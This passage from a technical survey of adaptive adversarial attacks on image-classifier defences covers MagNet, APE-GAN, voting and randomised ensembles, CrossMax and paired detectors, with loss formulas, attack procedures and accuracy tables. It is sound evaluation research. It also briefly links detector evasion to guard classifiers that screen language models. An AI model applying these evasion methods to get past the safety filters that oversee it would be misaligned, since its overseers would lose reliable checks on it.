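The first term is the usual squared L2 distance. The classifier loss ℓ_c applies the C&W penalty to the output of every local reformer Rⱼ and adds up the results:

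ℓ_c(x′) = Σⱼ max( max{Z(Rⱼ(x′))ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(Rⱼ(x′))ₜ , −κ )

Suppose κ = 1, as in their attack, and there are two local reformers. After the first, the target class leads by 1.4, and after the second it trails by 0.3. The first contributes −1, because the penalty cannot go below −κ, and the second contributes 0.3. Increasing the lead after the first reformer would not reduce its penalty, so the gradient of ℓ_c comes entirely from the second. The search therefore works on whichever reformers do not yet give the target class a lead of κ.

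The detector loss works in a similar way:

ℓ_d(x′) = Σⱼ max( Dⱼ(x′) − τⱼ , 0 )

Here Dⱼ is a local detector's score, such as its reconstruction error, and τⱼ is its threshold. A score of 0.05 against a threshold of 0.03 adds 0.02 to the loss. A score below the threshold adds nothing, so lowering it further does not reduce the loss.

The constant d weights the detector loss, just as c weights the classifier loss. If d is too small, the search finds images that fool the classifier but that the detectors reject. If d is too large, the search mainly lowers the detector loss. Carlini and Wagner used binary search to find both constants simultaneously, and ran 10,000 steps of gradient descent.

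Carlini and Wagner also made the local detectors stricter than the real ones. The local thresholds rejected 1% of clean images and the defender's rejected 0.1%, so an image that barely passed the local detectors had some margin on the real ones. Meng and Chen used 0.1% for MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 they allowed 0.5% for the reconstruction detector and 1% for each of the other two. If Carlini and Wagner's defender also used 0.1% on CIFAR-10, its detectors were more lenient than Meng and Chen's.

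Carlini and Wagner tested the finished images on the defender's copy of MagNet, whose autoencoders they had not used in the attack. On MNIST, 99% succeeded, with an average L2 change of 2.25, compared with 1.64 for an unprotected classifier. On CIFAR-10, 100% succeeded, and the average change rose from 0.30 to 0.45. MagNet made the attacker change images by 37% more on MNIST and 50% more on CIFAR-10, but it almost never stopped the attack. Each attack targeted a randomly chosen wrong class, which is normally harder than causing an error of any kind, the aim of Meng and Chen's attacks. Carlini and Wagner did not tune the number of autoencoders, κ or the thresholds, and expected tuning them to reduce the distortion.

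### Was this a fair test of the grey-box claim?

Meng and Chen reported that C&W always succeeded against a reformer it could use directly, and they did not claim that MagNet would withstand a white-box attacker. They argued that any imperfect classifier has adversarial examples, and that a defender can at best make them hard to find. They also acknowledged that their good results might be due to weak attacks.

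Meng and Chen's claim concerned a grey-box attacker, whom they define as knowing the network structure, the settings, the training set and the number of training epochs, but not the parameters. This is enough to train a copy, so the attack through local copies falls within the claim, and it is hard to see what else an attacker with this knowledge would do. Carlini and Wagner had already used local substitutes in their study of ten detectors, but they gave the attacker a separate training set, which is slightly less information than Meng and Chen allowed.

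Keeping the parameters secret can be reasonable. Carlini and colleagues accept that a defence may hold a small secret, as encryption does, if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker can't extract it by querying the system. Meng and Chen also drew on encryption, treating the choice of autoencoder as a kind of key. But encryption is secure only if the wrong key is useless. The local autoencoders were all wrong keys, yet images computed on 32 of them fooled others trained in the same way, so the attacker didn't need to extract the secret.

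Meng and Chen expected an attacker to need examples that work on every autoencoder in the collection, and thought a larger, more varied collection would make this harder. They used one reformer at a time in their experiment, so it did not test this idea. Carlini and colleagues warn that a very large number of random choices may add little security, since an example that works on a moderate number of them often works on the rest.

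The same method works outside image classification. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) reports that attacks computed on one retrained copy of a file-type classifier succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 90% for attacks computed with the real parameters. Adding more copies closed most of the gap.

### APE-GAN needed only a small change to the attack

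Carlini and Wagner also attacked APE-GAN, which they had not planned to do, because it resembled MagNet. In *APE-GAN*, Shen, Jin and colleagues (2017) trained a purifier to turn adversarial images back into clean ones. They used a generative adversarial network, in which a generator G produces images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. G's training images came from a single-step gradient attack. At test time the discriminator is not used, and the classifier labels G's output.

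Shen and colleagues reported that this cut the error rate under the L2 version of C&W from 100% to 1.5% on MNIST and to 30.5% on CIFAR-10. They computed the attacks on the classifier without the generator. They called these attacks white-box because the attacker knew the classifier completely, whereas Meng and Chen had called practically the same test black-box because the attacker did not know the defence. Athalye and colleagues suggest listing exactly what the attacker knows instead of using these labels.

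To attack the complete defence, Carlini and Wagner replaced Z(x′) in the C&W loss with Z(G(x′)). The generator is differentiable and deterministic and never rejects an input, so the generator and classifier together behave like one ordinary network. The attack succeeded every time, with an average L2 change of 2.17 on MNIST and 0.72 on CIFAR-10, compared with 2.04 and 0.43 for the unprotected classifiers. Those classifiers differ from the ones in the MagNet experiment, so each increase is meaningful only against its own baseline.

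The generator sometimes made the attack's changes larger. In one comparison, the adversarial images were an average distance of 4.3 from the originals before the generator processed them and 5.8 after, and faint lines that the attack had added became more visible. Shen and colleagues had trained the generator to remove the changes made by one simple attack, but an attack that included the generator could find changes that it amplified.

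Meng and Chen's white-box result shows that MagNet's reformer would have been just as easy to attack on its own. The MagNet attack took extra work because of the detectors and the unknown parameters.

### A different norm was enough for an oblivious attack

Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*, returned to the easier test that MagNet had seemed to pass. Their attacker knew the classifier and was unaware of MagNet. They used the elastic-net attack, EAD, which adds one term to the C&W objective:

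minimise c · f(x′) + ‖x′ − x‖₂² + β ‖x′ − x‖₁

Here f is the C&W penalty for not yet fooling the classifier. The new term is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes to all the pixels, and β sets its weight. With β = 0, this is the ordinary C&W attack. After each gradient step, EAD undoes any pixel change of β or less and shrinks the others by β. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and β = 0.1, a change of 0.07 disappears and a change of 0.30 becomes 0.20. EAD therefore tends to change fewer pixels, but by larger amounts.

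On MNIST, up to 90.2% of EAD's untargeted examples got past MagNet, against at most 10% for C&W. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 79.8% and 52%. EAD did best at κ = 15, in the range where the reformer was weakening and the detectors were not yet effective. Meng and Chen had found such a range with C&W, but took MagNet's remaining accuracy there as a sign of strength.

EAD's successful examples were also further from the originals in L2 distance, at 2.80 against 1.48 on MNIST. The larger changes alone do not explain its success, because Lu and colleagues also ran C&W at much higher confidence settings, which produce larger changes, and its success rate never exceeded 10%. Knowing the defence still helped, since Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded more often with smaller changes, although each team trained its own version of MagNet.

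Lu and colleagues could not reproduce the accuracy that Meng and Chen reported. C&W had a 52% success rate on CIFAR-10, compared with less than 20% at any confidence setting in the MagNet paper. Part of this difference may therefore come from the retrained defence. The comparison between EAD and C&W doesn't have this problem, because both attacked the same networks.

Lu and colleagues also tried to strengthen MagNet, using suggestions from Meng. Adding two Jensen-Shannon detectors on MNIST lowered EAD's best success rate to 55.6%. Widening the autoencoders from 3 filters per layer to 256 improved the defence against C&W but weakened it against EAD, whose best success rate rose from 90.2% to 94.3% on MNIST and from 79.8% to 93.7% on CIFAR-10.

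Carlini and colleagues say that an attack has to respect the limits a defence states, so an L1 attack would not break a defence that promised only L2 robustness. Meng and Chen stated no such limit for MagNet. They described it as independent of how the attacker produces adversarial examples, and conjectured that their results would generalise to other attacks. They sensibly tested it with C&W, the strongest attack they knew, in three norms and at many confidence settings. Adding one term to C&W's objective still made a large difference, so trying one attack at many strengths is a poor substitute for trying attacks that change images in different ways.

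Carlini and colleagues also advise authors to quote an old defence's accuracy under the strongest known attack instead of the figure first published. Recent papers describe MagNet differently. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) repeats the claim that it is effective against black-box and grey-box attacks, whereas *Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, 2026) lists it among detectors that adaptive attackers routinely bypass.

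## Ensembles that decide by vote

Some defences run several classifiers on the same image and decide its label by vote. Their designers hope that a change that fools one network will not fool most of the others. A vote has no useful gradient for an attack to follow, so evaluators usually attack a differentiable substitute, and their results depend on how closely the substitute matches the vote.

### What evaluators put in place of the vote

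Suppose three classifiers label a photograph as either "cat" or "dog", and they assign "cat" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. All three vote "cat". An attack that lowers these probabilities to 0.7, 0.6 and 0.51 has made progress, but all three still vote "cat". The vote count changes only when a classifier changes its vote, so the count's derivative with respect to the image is zero almost everywhere.

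Evaluators work around the vote by averaging the members' probabilities, adding up their logits, or attacking one member alone and hoping that the result transfers. The average can disagree with the vote in either direction. Suppose an attacker wants three members to change their decision from "cat" to "dog". If their probabilities for "cat" are 0.55, 0.55 and 0.05, the average is 0.38, which favours "dog", but the vote is still "cat" by two to one. If the probabilities are 0.45, 0.45 and 0.95, the attacker has already won the vote, although the average of 0.62 favours "cat".

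Averaged logits can differ from the vote even more, because logits have no upper or lower limit and one extreme member can outweigh all the others. But they tend to give a stronger gradient. *Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability* (2024) shows that the gradient of averaged probabilities contains the factor p(1 − p), where p is a member's probability for the true class. This factor is about 0.01 when p = 0.99. For efficiency, the paper ranks attacking the models one after another above averaging logits, and averaging logits above averaging probabilities.

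No substitute is needed if the defence averages its networks' outputs. *E-SMAD* (2026), for example, averages logits, so the C&W penalty applies to it directly. The choice of rule also slightly affects the defence's performance. *On the Robustness of Distributed Machine Learning against Transfer Attacks* (2024) found that clean accuracy was 2–3% lower and robustness 1–2% lower with majority voting than with averaged probabilities.

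*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) proves that the majority vote of an odd number of models stays the same for every perturbation within the budget if more than half of the models each keep giving the same answer. This supports voting as a defence, but only when most members are robust on their own. Otherwise, the defence depends on no single image fooling most of the members at once. Combined language-model safeguards face the same problem of shared failures.

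### Combinations of weak defences

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested whether several weak defences combine to make a strong one. With full knowledge of each defence, they attacked three combinations using versions of the C&W attack and found an adversarial example for every image they tried. The distances below are average L2 changes to images with pixel values from 0 to 1.

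Feature squeezing, a defence by Xu and colleagues, runs one classifier on three versions of an image: the original, a copy with fewer colour levels and a copy smoothed with a median filter. It rejects the image if any two of the resulting probability vectors are too far apart. Reducing the colour levels should remove small changes to many pixels, and smoothing should remove large changes to a few.

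Colour reduction rounds pixel values, so it has no useful gradient. He and colleagues therefore computed the gradient from only the other two copies but used all three to check whether an image passed, which is transfer testing in the sense used earlier.

| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Smoothing alone | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| Colour reduction alone | 3.86 | 0.945 |
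| Combined detector | 4.76 | 0.601 |

On MNIST, the combination required 23% more change than colour reduction alone. On CIFAR-10 it seems to have required less. This is odd because nearly any image that passes the combined check must also fool the classifier after colour reduction, so the figure of 0.945 for colour reduction alone is probably too high. To attack colour reduction alone, the team followed the ordinary classifier's gradient from several random starting points and kept the images that still fooled the classifier after rounding. The combined attack used the gradient from the smoothed copy, which may have led it to images that were more likely to work after rounding. The successful CIFAR-10 images had a lower average disagreement score than clean ones (0.168 against 0.225).

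The second combination, Abbasi and Gagné's ensemble of specialists, has 21 classifiers for the ten MNIST digits. One is a generalist trained on all ten. For each digit, one specialist is trained only on the digits most often confused with it under attack, and another only on the remaining digits. If the generalist and every specialist trained on a digit choose that digit, the system averages their outputs. Otherwise it averages the outputs of all 21, which should give a low confidence and reveal the attack.

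Exactly one specialist in each pair can output a given digit, so an attacker has to make ten specialists and the generalist choose the target digit. He et al. added up the C&W penalties of those eleven networks and ignored the other ten. They kept only adversarial images that the system classified with more confidence than its average on clean images. The average change to these images was 3.87, only 6% more than the 3.65 for similarly confident examples against a single classifier.

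The last combination joined three detectors that other researchers had designed separately, and rejected an image if any of them flagged it. He and colleagues used the highest of the three detector scores to add an "adversarial" class to the classifier, then ran C&W on the enlarged classifier with one of the ordinary classes as the target. The change needed for a successful attack on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.11 to 0.18.

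They also tested how often examples computed against one detector fooled the others. Examples computed against either of the two stronger detectors fooled the weakest more than 90% of the time and the other strong one 43% or 51% of the time. The detectors' weaknesses overlapped only partly, but a joint attack still succeeded every time.

### Removing an obstacle or changing the rule

An evaluator may alter an ensemble to make an attack run, either by removing a numerical obstacle or by changing the decision rule. Removing a numerical obstacle leaves every decision unchanged. For example, taking the logarithm of all the class scores never changes which one is highest. Changing the rule, for example by replacing a vote with an average, can give some images a different label, so the evaluator then has to run the attack's finished images through the original rule. Tramèr and colleagues re-tested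 three ensembles on CIFAR-10, with changes ranging from none to a new rule.

Verma and Swami's defence uses error-correcting codes. Each class has a codeword, a string of zeros and ones, and each network predicts one digit of it. The defence returns the class whose codeword is closest to the combined predictions. Because each network learns a different division of the classes, Verma and Swami expected adversarial examples not to transfer from one network to another. They reported 57% accuracy at ε = 0.031.

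They also reported nearly 40% accuracy at ε = 0.5, which cannot be the accuracy under the strongest possible attack. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so an attacker who can change each one by up to 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey, and no classifier can do better than guess on those images.

The cause was the series of functions applied to each network's raw output: a sigmoid, which squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1, then a logarithm, a softmax and another logarithm. When the raw output is large, the sigmoid's value is so close to 1 that its gradient rounds to zero, as in defensive distillation. Tramèr and colleagues removed the sigmoids and the logarithm used in merging the predictions, and replaced the usual loss with the C&W margin. This brought accuracy below 20% at ε = 0.031. To get below 5%, they also targeted each of the nine wrong classes in turn, restarted each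 attempt five times and accepted a success at any step.

Removing the sigmoids can change the decision, whereas removing the logarithm only removes an obstacle to the attack. Suppose two classes have the codewords 111 and 000, and the raw outputs are 2, 2 and −5. The sigmoids turn these into 0.88, 0.88 and 0.01, which is closer to 111. Without the sigmoids, the outputs add up to −1, which gives 000, because the one extreme output outweighs the other two. An attack on the simplified version could therefore stop at an image that the real defence still classifies correctly.

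The idea behind the defence may still have some value. In *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, Philippon and Gagné (2023) tested redesigned versions with adaptive attacks and found them more robust than ordinary ensembles.

Tramèr and colleagues did not need to alter the second defence, by Pang and colleagues, at all. It averages its members' probabilities, and its training rewards the members for disagreeing about the classes they consider less likely. Its designers reported 48% accuracy at ε = 0.01, using ten steps of PGD. The re-test began with their own code and changed only the search:

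| Attack | Accuracy at ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|
| Original evaluation | 48% |
| Step size tripled | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| 250 steps, three attempts per image | 7% |
| A different attack added for the remaining images | 5% |
| That attack repeated | 0% |

The added attack, by Brendel and colleagues, starts from a heavily altered image that the ensemble already misclassifies and moves along the decision boundary towards the original.

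The original step size was a tenth of ε, so ten steps could move a pixel by at most ε. PGD starts from a random point, and a pixel that started at one end of its allowed range could never reach the other end, 2ε away. This probably explains why, in the original results, a version of the attack that starts from the unaltered image often did better than PGD. The designers had run many attacks, but several were similar to PGD and used the same short search.

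EMPIR, the third defence, takes a true majority vote among three networks. One computes at full precision, while the other two store their weights and internal values in two or four bits. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the three probability vectors and ran 100 steps of PGD on the average. They knew this was formally the wrong objective, because the attack needs only two wrong votes and can leave the third network completely right.

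Attacking the averaged loss still worked, reducing accuracy to 1.5% at ε = 0.031. The original evaluation had reported 13.5% at ε = 0.1, so the re-test did more damage with less than a third of the perturbation budget. The averaged loss is highest when all three networks reject the true class, which is more than the attacker needs to change the vote. None of the networks seems to have been robust enough for this extra demand to matter, but against more robust ones it could have wasted much of the budget.

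### One member chosen at random

Some ensembles pick one member at random for each image instead of counting votes. Their accuracy on an image is the probability of picking a member that classifies it correctly. With two or three members, an evaluator can calculate the average loss exactly, so expectation over transformation (EOT) needs no sampling. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) proposed such a defence with two networks. The first network undergoes ordinary adversarial training, and the second trains on adversarial examples computed against the first.

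*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) showed that even an exact average can send an attack in the wrong direction. For example, two classifiers might each be chosen half the time and both be right about an input at (0, 0). Their scores are 1 − x₁ and 1 − x₂, and each classifier is wrong when its score is negative. The attacker may move the input by an L2 distance of up to 1.2.

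The average loss is highest on the diagonal, at about (0.85, 0.85), where both scores are still 0.15 and both classifiers are right, so measured accuracy is 100%. But moving to (1.2, 0) fools the first classifier and cuts accuracy to 50%. Fooling both would take a distance of 1.41, which is over the budget. PGD on the average loss attacks a blend of the two classifiers that the defence never uses. Averaging the logits, as *Randomization matters* recommends, leads to the same point on the diagonal.

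An earlier paper, *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (2019), stated that attacking an average can be arbitrarily ineffective. It also proved that finding the best attack is computationally intractable in general when the number of classifiers grows with the dimension of the data.

Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack, ARC, takes the members one at a time, starting with the one the defence chooses most often. It finds the shortest path to that member's decision boundary and adds a step in that direction to the current change, large enough to fool the member if the budget allows. It then rescales the result to fit the budget and keeps it only if the ensemble's expected accuracy does not rise. In the example, ARC moves to (1.2, 0) for the first classifier and finds no improvement from the second. For neural networks, it treats each member as linear near the current image and repeats the process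 in small steps.

For linear classifiers, Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that ARC always finds an adversarial example if one exists and all members classify the original input correctly. For neural networks, the evidence is experimental. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, an ensemble of two small networks kept 61.1% accuracy under PGD on the average loss but only 40.7% under ARC. A single adversarially trained network of the same design kept 45.7% under PGD. The ensemble had appeared 15 points more robust than the single network, but it was less robust than one of its own members. All five network designs they tried gave the same result, with accuracy 14 to 20 points lower under ARC than under PGD.

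Giving PGD ten random restarts weakened the attack, raising measured accuracy from 61.1% to 63.0%. The extra computation didn't help because restarts find images with a higher average loss, and such images can fool fewer members, as on the diagonal in the example.

ARC also did well against three networks trained to have different weaknesses. Attacks transferred poorly between them, with each network keeping about 87% accuracy on examples computed against another. Choosing among the three at random gave 43.4% accuracy under PGD on the average loss and 14.9% under ARC, again at 8/255, which means that an image attacked with ARC fooled about 2.5 of the three on average. Low transfer between members is therefore weak evidence that no image can fool them together. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) later changed ARC to visit the members in random order,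 so that it does not favour any of them.

Averaging does work against some randomised ensembles. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, combined three adversarially trained networks of different designs. At 8/255, the ensemble's accuracy was about 65% under PGD without averaging. Under the version of AutoAttack that uses EOT, it was between 29% and 47%, depending on the training, which was slightly below the members' average accuracy when PGD was run on each separately.

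The same paper shows how random choice can hide a different weakness. Boytsov and colleagues put a small preprocessing network in front of a classifier and trained that network to mask the gradient while hardly changing the image. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracies at 8/255.

| Attack | One network | Three, chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient attacks from AutoAttack | 92.4% | 92.4% |
| The same, followed by random search | 41.0% | 90.8% |
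| Transfer from the version without preprocessing | 15.2% | 18.2% |

Random search needs no gradient, so it exposed much of the masking in the single network. It failed against the ensemble because it compares scores between queries, and the ensemble's scores changed with every draw. Choosing at random added about 50 points to the accuracy under AutoAttack but only three under the transfer attack, which is within the margin of error.

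Some designers still deliberately make gradients harder to use. *CEAR* (2026) adds noise to its members' logits to hinder gradient-based attacks and then takes a vote, so its resistance to those attacks is weak evidence of robustness. It also reports certified accuracy, which is much stronger evidence because it rests on a statistical guarantee rather than on the failure of particular attacks.

### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

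Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, built an ensemble inside a single network. The defence makes noisy copies of an image at four resolutions and feeds them to the network together. Small classifiers attached to the network's intermediate layers each produce logits, and a rule called CrossMax combines them. The authors had noticed that when an attack targets the final layer, classifiers on most of the earlier layers still predict the original class.

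They designed CrossMax to stop one extreme member from dominating, as it can when the defence averages logits. Suppose three members give these logits for cat, dog and ship:

| Member | Cat | Dog | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| C, under attack | 0 | 20 | 0 |

Averaging gives "dog" the highest score, 8.3 against 3 for "cat". CrossMax first subtracts each member's highest logit from its row, which leaves (0, −2, −5), (0, −2, −3) and (−20, 0, −20). It then subtracts the highest value in each column, which only changes the "ship" column, to −2, 0 and −17. Finally, it takes the middle value for each class, which is 0 for "cat" and −2 for the other two, so the answer is "cat". When the members are layers of one network, the defence takes the third-highest value instead of the middle one.

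This also makes the gradient hard to use, because each class score depends on only a few of the logits, and changing the image can change which ones.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, under AutoAttack at 8/255. They also compared CrossMax with four variants that omitted or reordered its subtractions. At 4/255, CrossMax kept 22% accuracy and the variants kept at most 4%. They took a similar comparison on the full defence as a sign that CrossMax was probably not masking gradients. But a rule that masks gradients would also do well in such a comparison if the same gradient attack were used on every variant.

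In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues trained the defence from its public code. They replaced CrossMax with a plain average of the logits, computed adversarial examples on that version and tested them on the original defence. All figures are for ε = 8/255, on 100 images from each dataset.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
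|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD on the full defence, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on the averaged version, then transferred | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| EOT added | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps, more samples and a margin loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Combined with a second attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

Adversarial examples computed without CrossMax worked better against the full defence than examples computed on the full defence itself. This is good evidence that CrossMax had been masking the gradient, because the examples computed without it should have failed if it had made the defence robust.

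On CIFAR-10, the fair comparison is a drop in robust accuracy from 62% to 11%. The 72% figure is for a larger combination of models that Fort and Lakshminarayanan did not release and that Zhang and colleagues did not attack.

The first version of their paper reported accuracy near zero because of a bug. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round measured its budget from the previous round's output instead of from the original image, so changes could grow to 160/255. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) documented the error, which the team acknowledged and corrected. Running the images through the full defence could not have revealed the error, because the images did fool the defence. The corrected PGD attack saves its images to disk, and a separate program evaluates them against the original defence and data.

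With the budget enforced, Fort measured a preliminary accuracy of over 20% on CIFAR-100. He used a stronger model that combines all 54 layers, so this does not contradict the 13.6%. He also questions whether every successful attack should count as a model error. He showed a lecture audience two attacked images and asked them to choose from a short list of classes. Most people agreed with the model's new labels, seeing a road instead of a house and a mountain instead of a sea. Two images are too few to show how common this is, and Zhang and colleagues found that only some of their own changes were recognisable as anything.

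## Classifiers paired with detectors

An attack on a classifier paired with a detector has to fool the classifier and avoid rejection by the detector within one perturbation budget. The attack on MagNet used a separate penalty for the detectors. Attackers face the same two requirements when a guard classifier screens a language model. Evaluators often add the two losses, and several detectors have looked strong mainly because that sum was hard to optimise.

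### Ten detectors in 2017

When Carlini and Wagner tested ten detection methods in 2017, six were much less effective than their designers believed, even against an oblivious attack. One of the six, by Metzen and colleagues, uses the classifier's internal values and caught 99% of the examples from simple attacks. Against the C&W attack, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and also rejected 28% of clean images. Another method worked on MNIST because the dataset's digits have blank borders, where attacks tend to leave faint marks. On CIFAR-10, the same method found no difference between clean and attacked images.

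Where the detector was a separate network, Carlini and Wagner merged it with the classifier as an extra "adversarial" class, as He and colleagues did with their three detectors. With N ordinary classes, the merged network G has the extra logit

G(x)_{N+1} = (Z_D(x) + 1) · max_j Z_F(x)_j

Z_F denotes the classifier's logits and Z_D the detector's output, which is positive when the detector classifies the image as adversarial. If the highest ordinary logit is 5, a Z_D of 0.4 makes the extra logit 7, so "adversarial" wins, while a Z_D of −0.4 makes it 3, so the ordinary class wins. Any image that G puts in an ordinary class has therefore passed the detector, and the C&W attack can run on G unchanged. On MNIST, the attack always succeeded against a detector by Gong and colleagues, and the average L2 change rose only from 2.05 to 2.31. Against Metzen's detector on CIFAR-10, the average change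 rose from 0.169 to 0.227, which is still too small to see.

The same construction failed against a detector by Feinman and colleagues, which runs the classifier many times with random neurons switched off and rejects the image if the answers vary too much. The detector still caught 60% of the attacked images because it computes the variation from probabilities instead of logits, so no single value of the constant c suited the whole search. Carlini and Wagner then dropped the detector from the loss. They sampled several fixed versions of the randomised network, summed the ordinary C&W penalties, and looked for an image that every version assigned to the target class. The answers on such an image hardly vary, so it also passes the detector. This attack succeeded 98% of the time, but it needed an average change of 1.1 on CIFAR-10, about five times the usual amount. They considered this detector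 the only one of the ten methods not completely broken.

Another of Feinman's detectors measures how typical an image's internal values are for its predicted class. The attack on it had two phases. The first found an ordinary adversarial example, and the second started from that example and added a penalty for detection. Splitting the attack allowed a different value of c in each phase.

### Why a weighted sum can stall

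PGD can clip an image back into the budget after each step, but not into the set that a detector accepts, since that set has a complicated shape. The usual solution is to minimise

L(x′) + λ · g(x′)

where L is low when the classifier gives the attacker's chosen label, g is the detector's score, and λ sets the balance.

Suppose an image has two pixels. The direction (2, 1) lowers the classifier loss fastest, and the direction (−1, 0) lowers the detector's score fastest. A step that follows their weighted sum, with weight λ on the detector, then moves along (2 − λ, 1). For a small step, progress towards each goal is the dot product of the step with that goal's direction.

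| λ | Step | Progress against the classifier | Progress against the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | 3 | −1 |
| 2.25 | (−0.25, 1) | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | (−1, 1) | −1 | 1 |

Only values of λ between 2 and 2.5 make progress towards both goals, and this range moves as the image changes. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) point out in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* that there may be no single λ that works throughout the search. They call the typical result "perturbation waste", in which the attack has pushed the detector's score far below the threshold while the classifier is still right, or has fooled the classifier by a wide margin while the detector still flags the image.

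### Asymmetrical adversarial training

*Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training* (Yin, Rohde and Kolouri, 2019) proposed a defence with one detector per class. The "dog" detector, for example, learns to give high scores to clean images of dogs and low scores to all other images, even after PGD has altered them to raise their scores. The training is asymmetrical because PGD never alters the dog images.

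The detectors can work in two ways. In the integrated version, an ordinary classifier picks a label, and the detector for that label accepts or rejects the image. In the detectors-only version, the system uses the label of the detector with the highest score, or rejects the image if that score is low.

Yin and colleagues tested their defence carefully. They first tried a merged network like Carlini and Wagner's, but the search got stuck with the detectors' scores still very low. They replaced it with a loss that pursues one goal at a time. For an image with true label y, classifier logits z and detector scores h, the attack maximises

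L(x′, y) = max{z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ y} − z(x′)_y, while the classifier still returns y

L(x′, y) = max{hᵢ(x′) : i ≠ y}, once it returns another class

The second line can make the attack raise the wrong detector's score. Suppose the true label is "cat", the attack has made the classifier return "dog", and a detector accepts an image if its score is at least 0. The "dog" detector gives −4 and the "ship" detector gives −1. The loss equals the higher score, so the attack raises the "ship" score. Even if that score reaches 1, the defence will still reject the image, because it uses only the "dog" detector.

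Tramèr and colleagues considered raising the score of whichever class the classifier currently returns. But if the classifier switched from "dog" to "ship" halfway through, the work on the "dog" detector would be lost. They therefore fixed a target class t in advance:

L_t(x′) = z(x′)_t − max{z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t}

L(x′, t) = L_t(x′) if L_t(x′) < κ, and h_t(x′) otherwise

The attack runs 100 PGD steps for each of the nine wrong classes t. It first makes the classifier return t by a small margin κ, then tries only to fool the detector for t. A larger margin would not help, because the defence ignores the classifier's confidence. The attack keeps the best result across the nine classes.

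For the detectors-only version, Yin and colleagues maximised the highest score among the wrong classes. If a picture of a cat scores 5 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for ship, adding 4 to every score raises this loss from 2 to 6, but the answer is still "cat". The replacement loss raises the target's score relative to the highest other score until the target leads by κ, then raises the target's score regardless of the other scores.

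These are the robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, with thresholds that reject 5% of clean images:

| Version | Original attack | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated | 30% | 11% |
| Detectors only | 55% | 37% |

The targeted attack also ran for more steps than the 20 that Yin and colleagues describe for their attacks on CIFAR-10. The extra steps probably explain little of the difference, because in their tests of individual detectors, 500 steps did hardly any more damage than 20.

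Even the detectors-only version was less robust than a network with ordinary adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues suggest this is because the detectors' training keeps the wrong detectors' scores low on attacked images but does nothing to keep the right detector's score high. Adversarially training every detector on every image might help.

They had initially expected the defence to withstand their attacks, and doubted that anyone could reduce its accuracy much further. The defence is simple and gives no reason to suspect masked gradients. An unlimited attack on one of its detectors produces a recognisable picture of that detector's class, as with other robust models. Their attack was also simple, which left less room for mistakes. Doubling the steps and using ten random restarts lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point. This evidence supports their view but does not prove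 it, because the defence has no formal guarantee.

### A detector that missed attacks not aimed at it

On MNIST, the integrated version of Yin's defence caught every adversarial example computed on the classifier alone. The next defence let most such examples through.

*Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* (Li, Bradshaw and Sharma, 2018) builds a classifier from a generative model. The classifier estimates the joint probability of the image and each label, and returns the label with the highest estimate. On CIFAR-10, the model takes features from an intermediate layer of VGG16, an existing image classifier, instead of pixels.

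Li and colleagues proposed several detectors for it. The KL detector compares the class probabilities for an image with the average probabilities for training images of the same label, and rejects the image if the Kullback-Leibler divergence between them is too large. In their main tests, the attacker did not know about the detectors. The KL detector caught more than 95% of C&W examples on MNIST. They expected this because C&W stops when the wrong class is barely ahead, and such near-ties are unusual for clean images.

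They also tried a weighted sum of losses against another of their detectors, which rejects an image if its joint probability with the predicted label is too low. The table shows results on MNIST at ε = 0.2, and its last column can be calculated from the other two.

| λ | Classifier's accuracy | Successful attacks detected | Images that got past both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.5% | 90.7% | 6% |
| 0.1 | 44.6% | 69.9% | 17% |
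| 1 | 71.2% | 22.4% | 22% |
| 10 | 90.5% | 11.5% | 8% |

Li and colleagues took this as evidence that an attacker cannot defeat both parts at once. But the evidence is weak, because a weighted sum can produce the same pattern even when a better search would defeat both, as in the two-pixel example.

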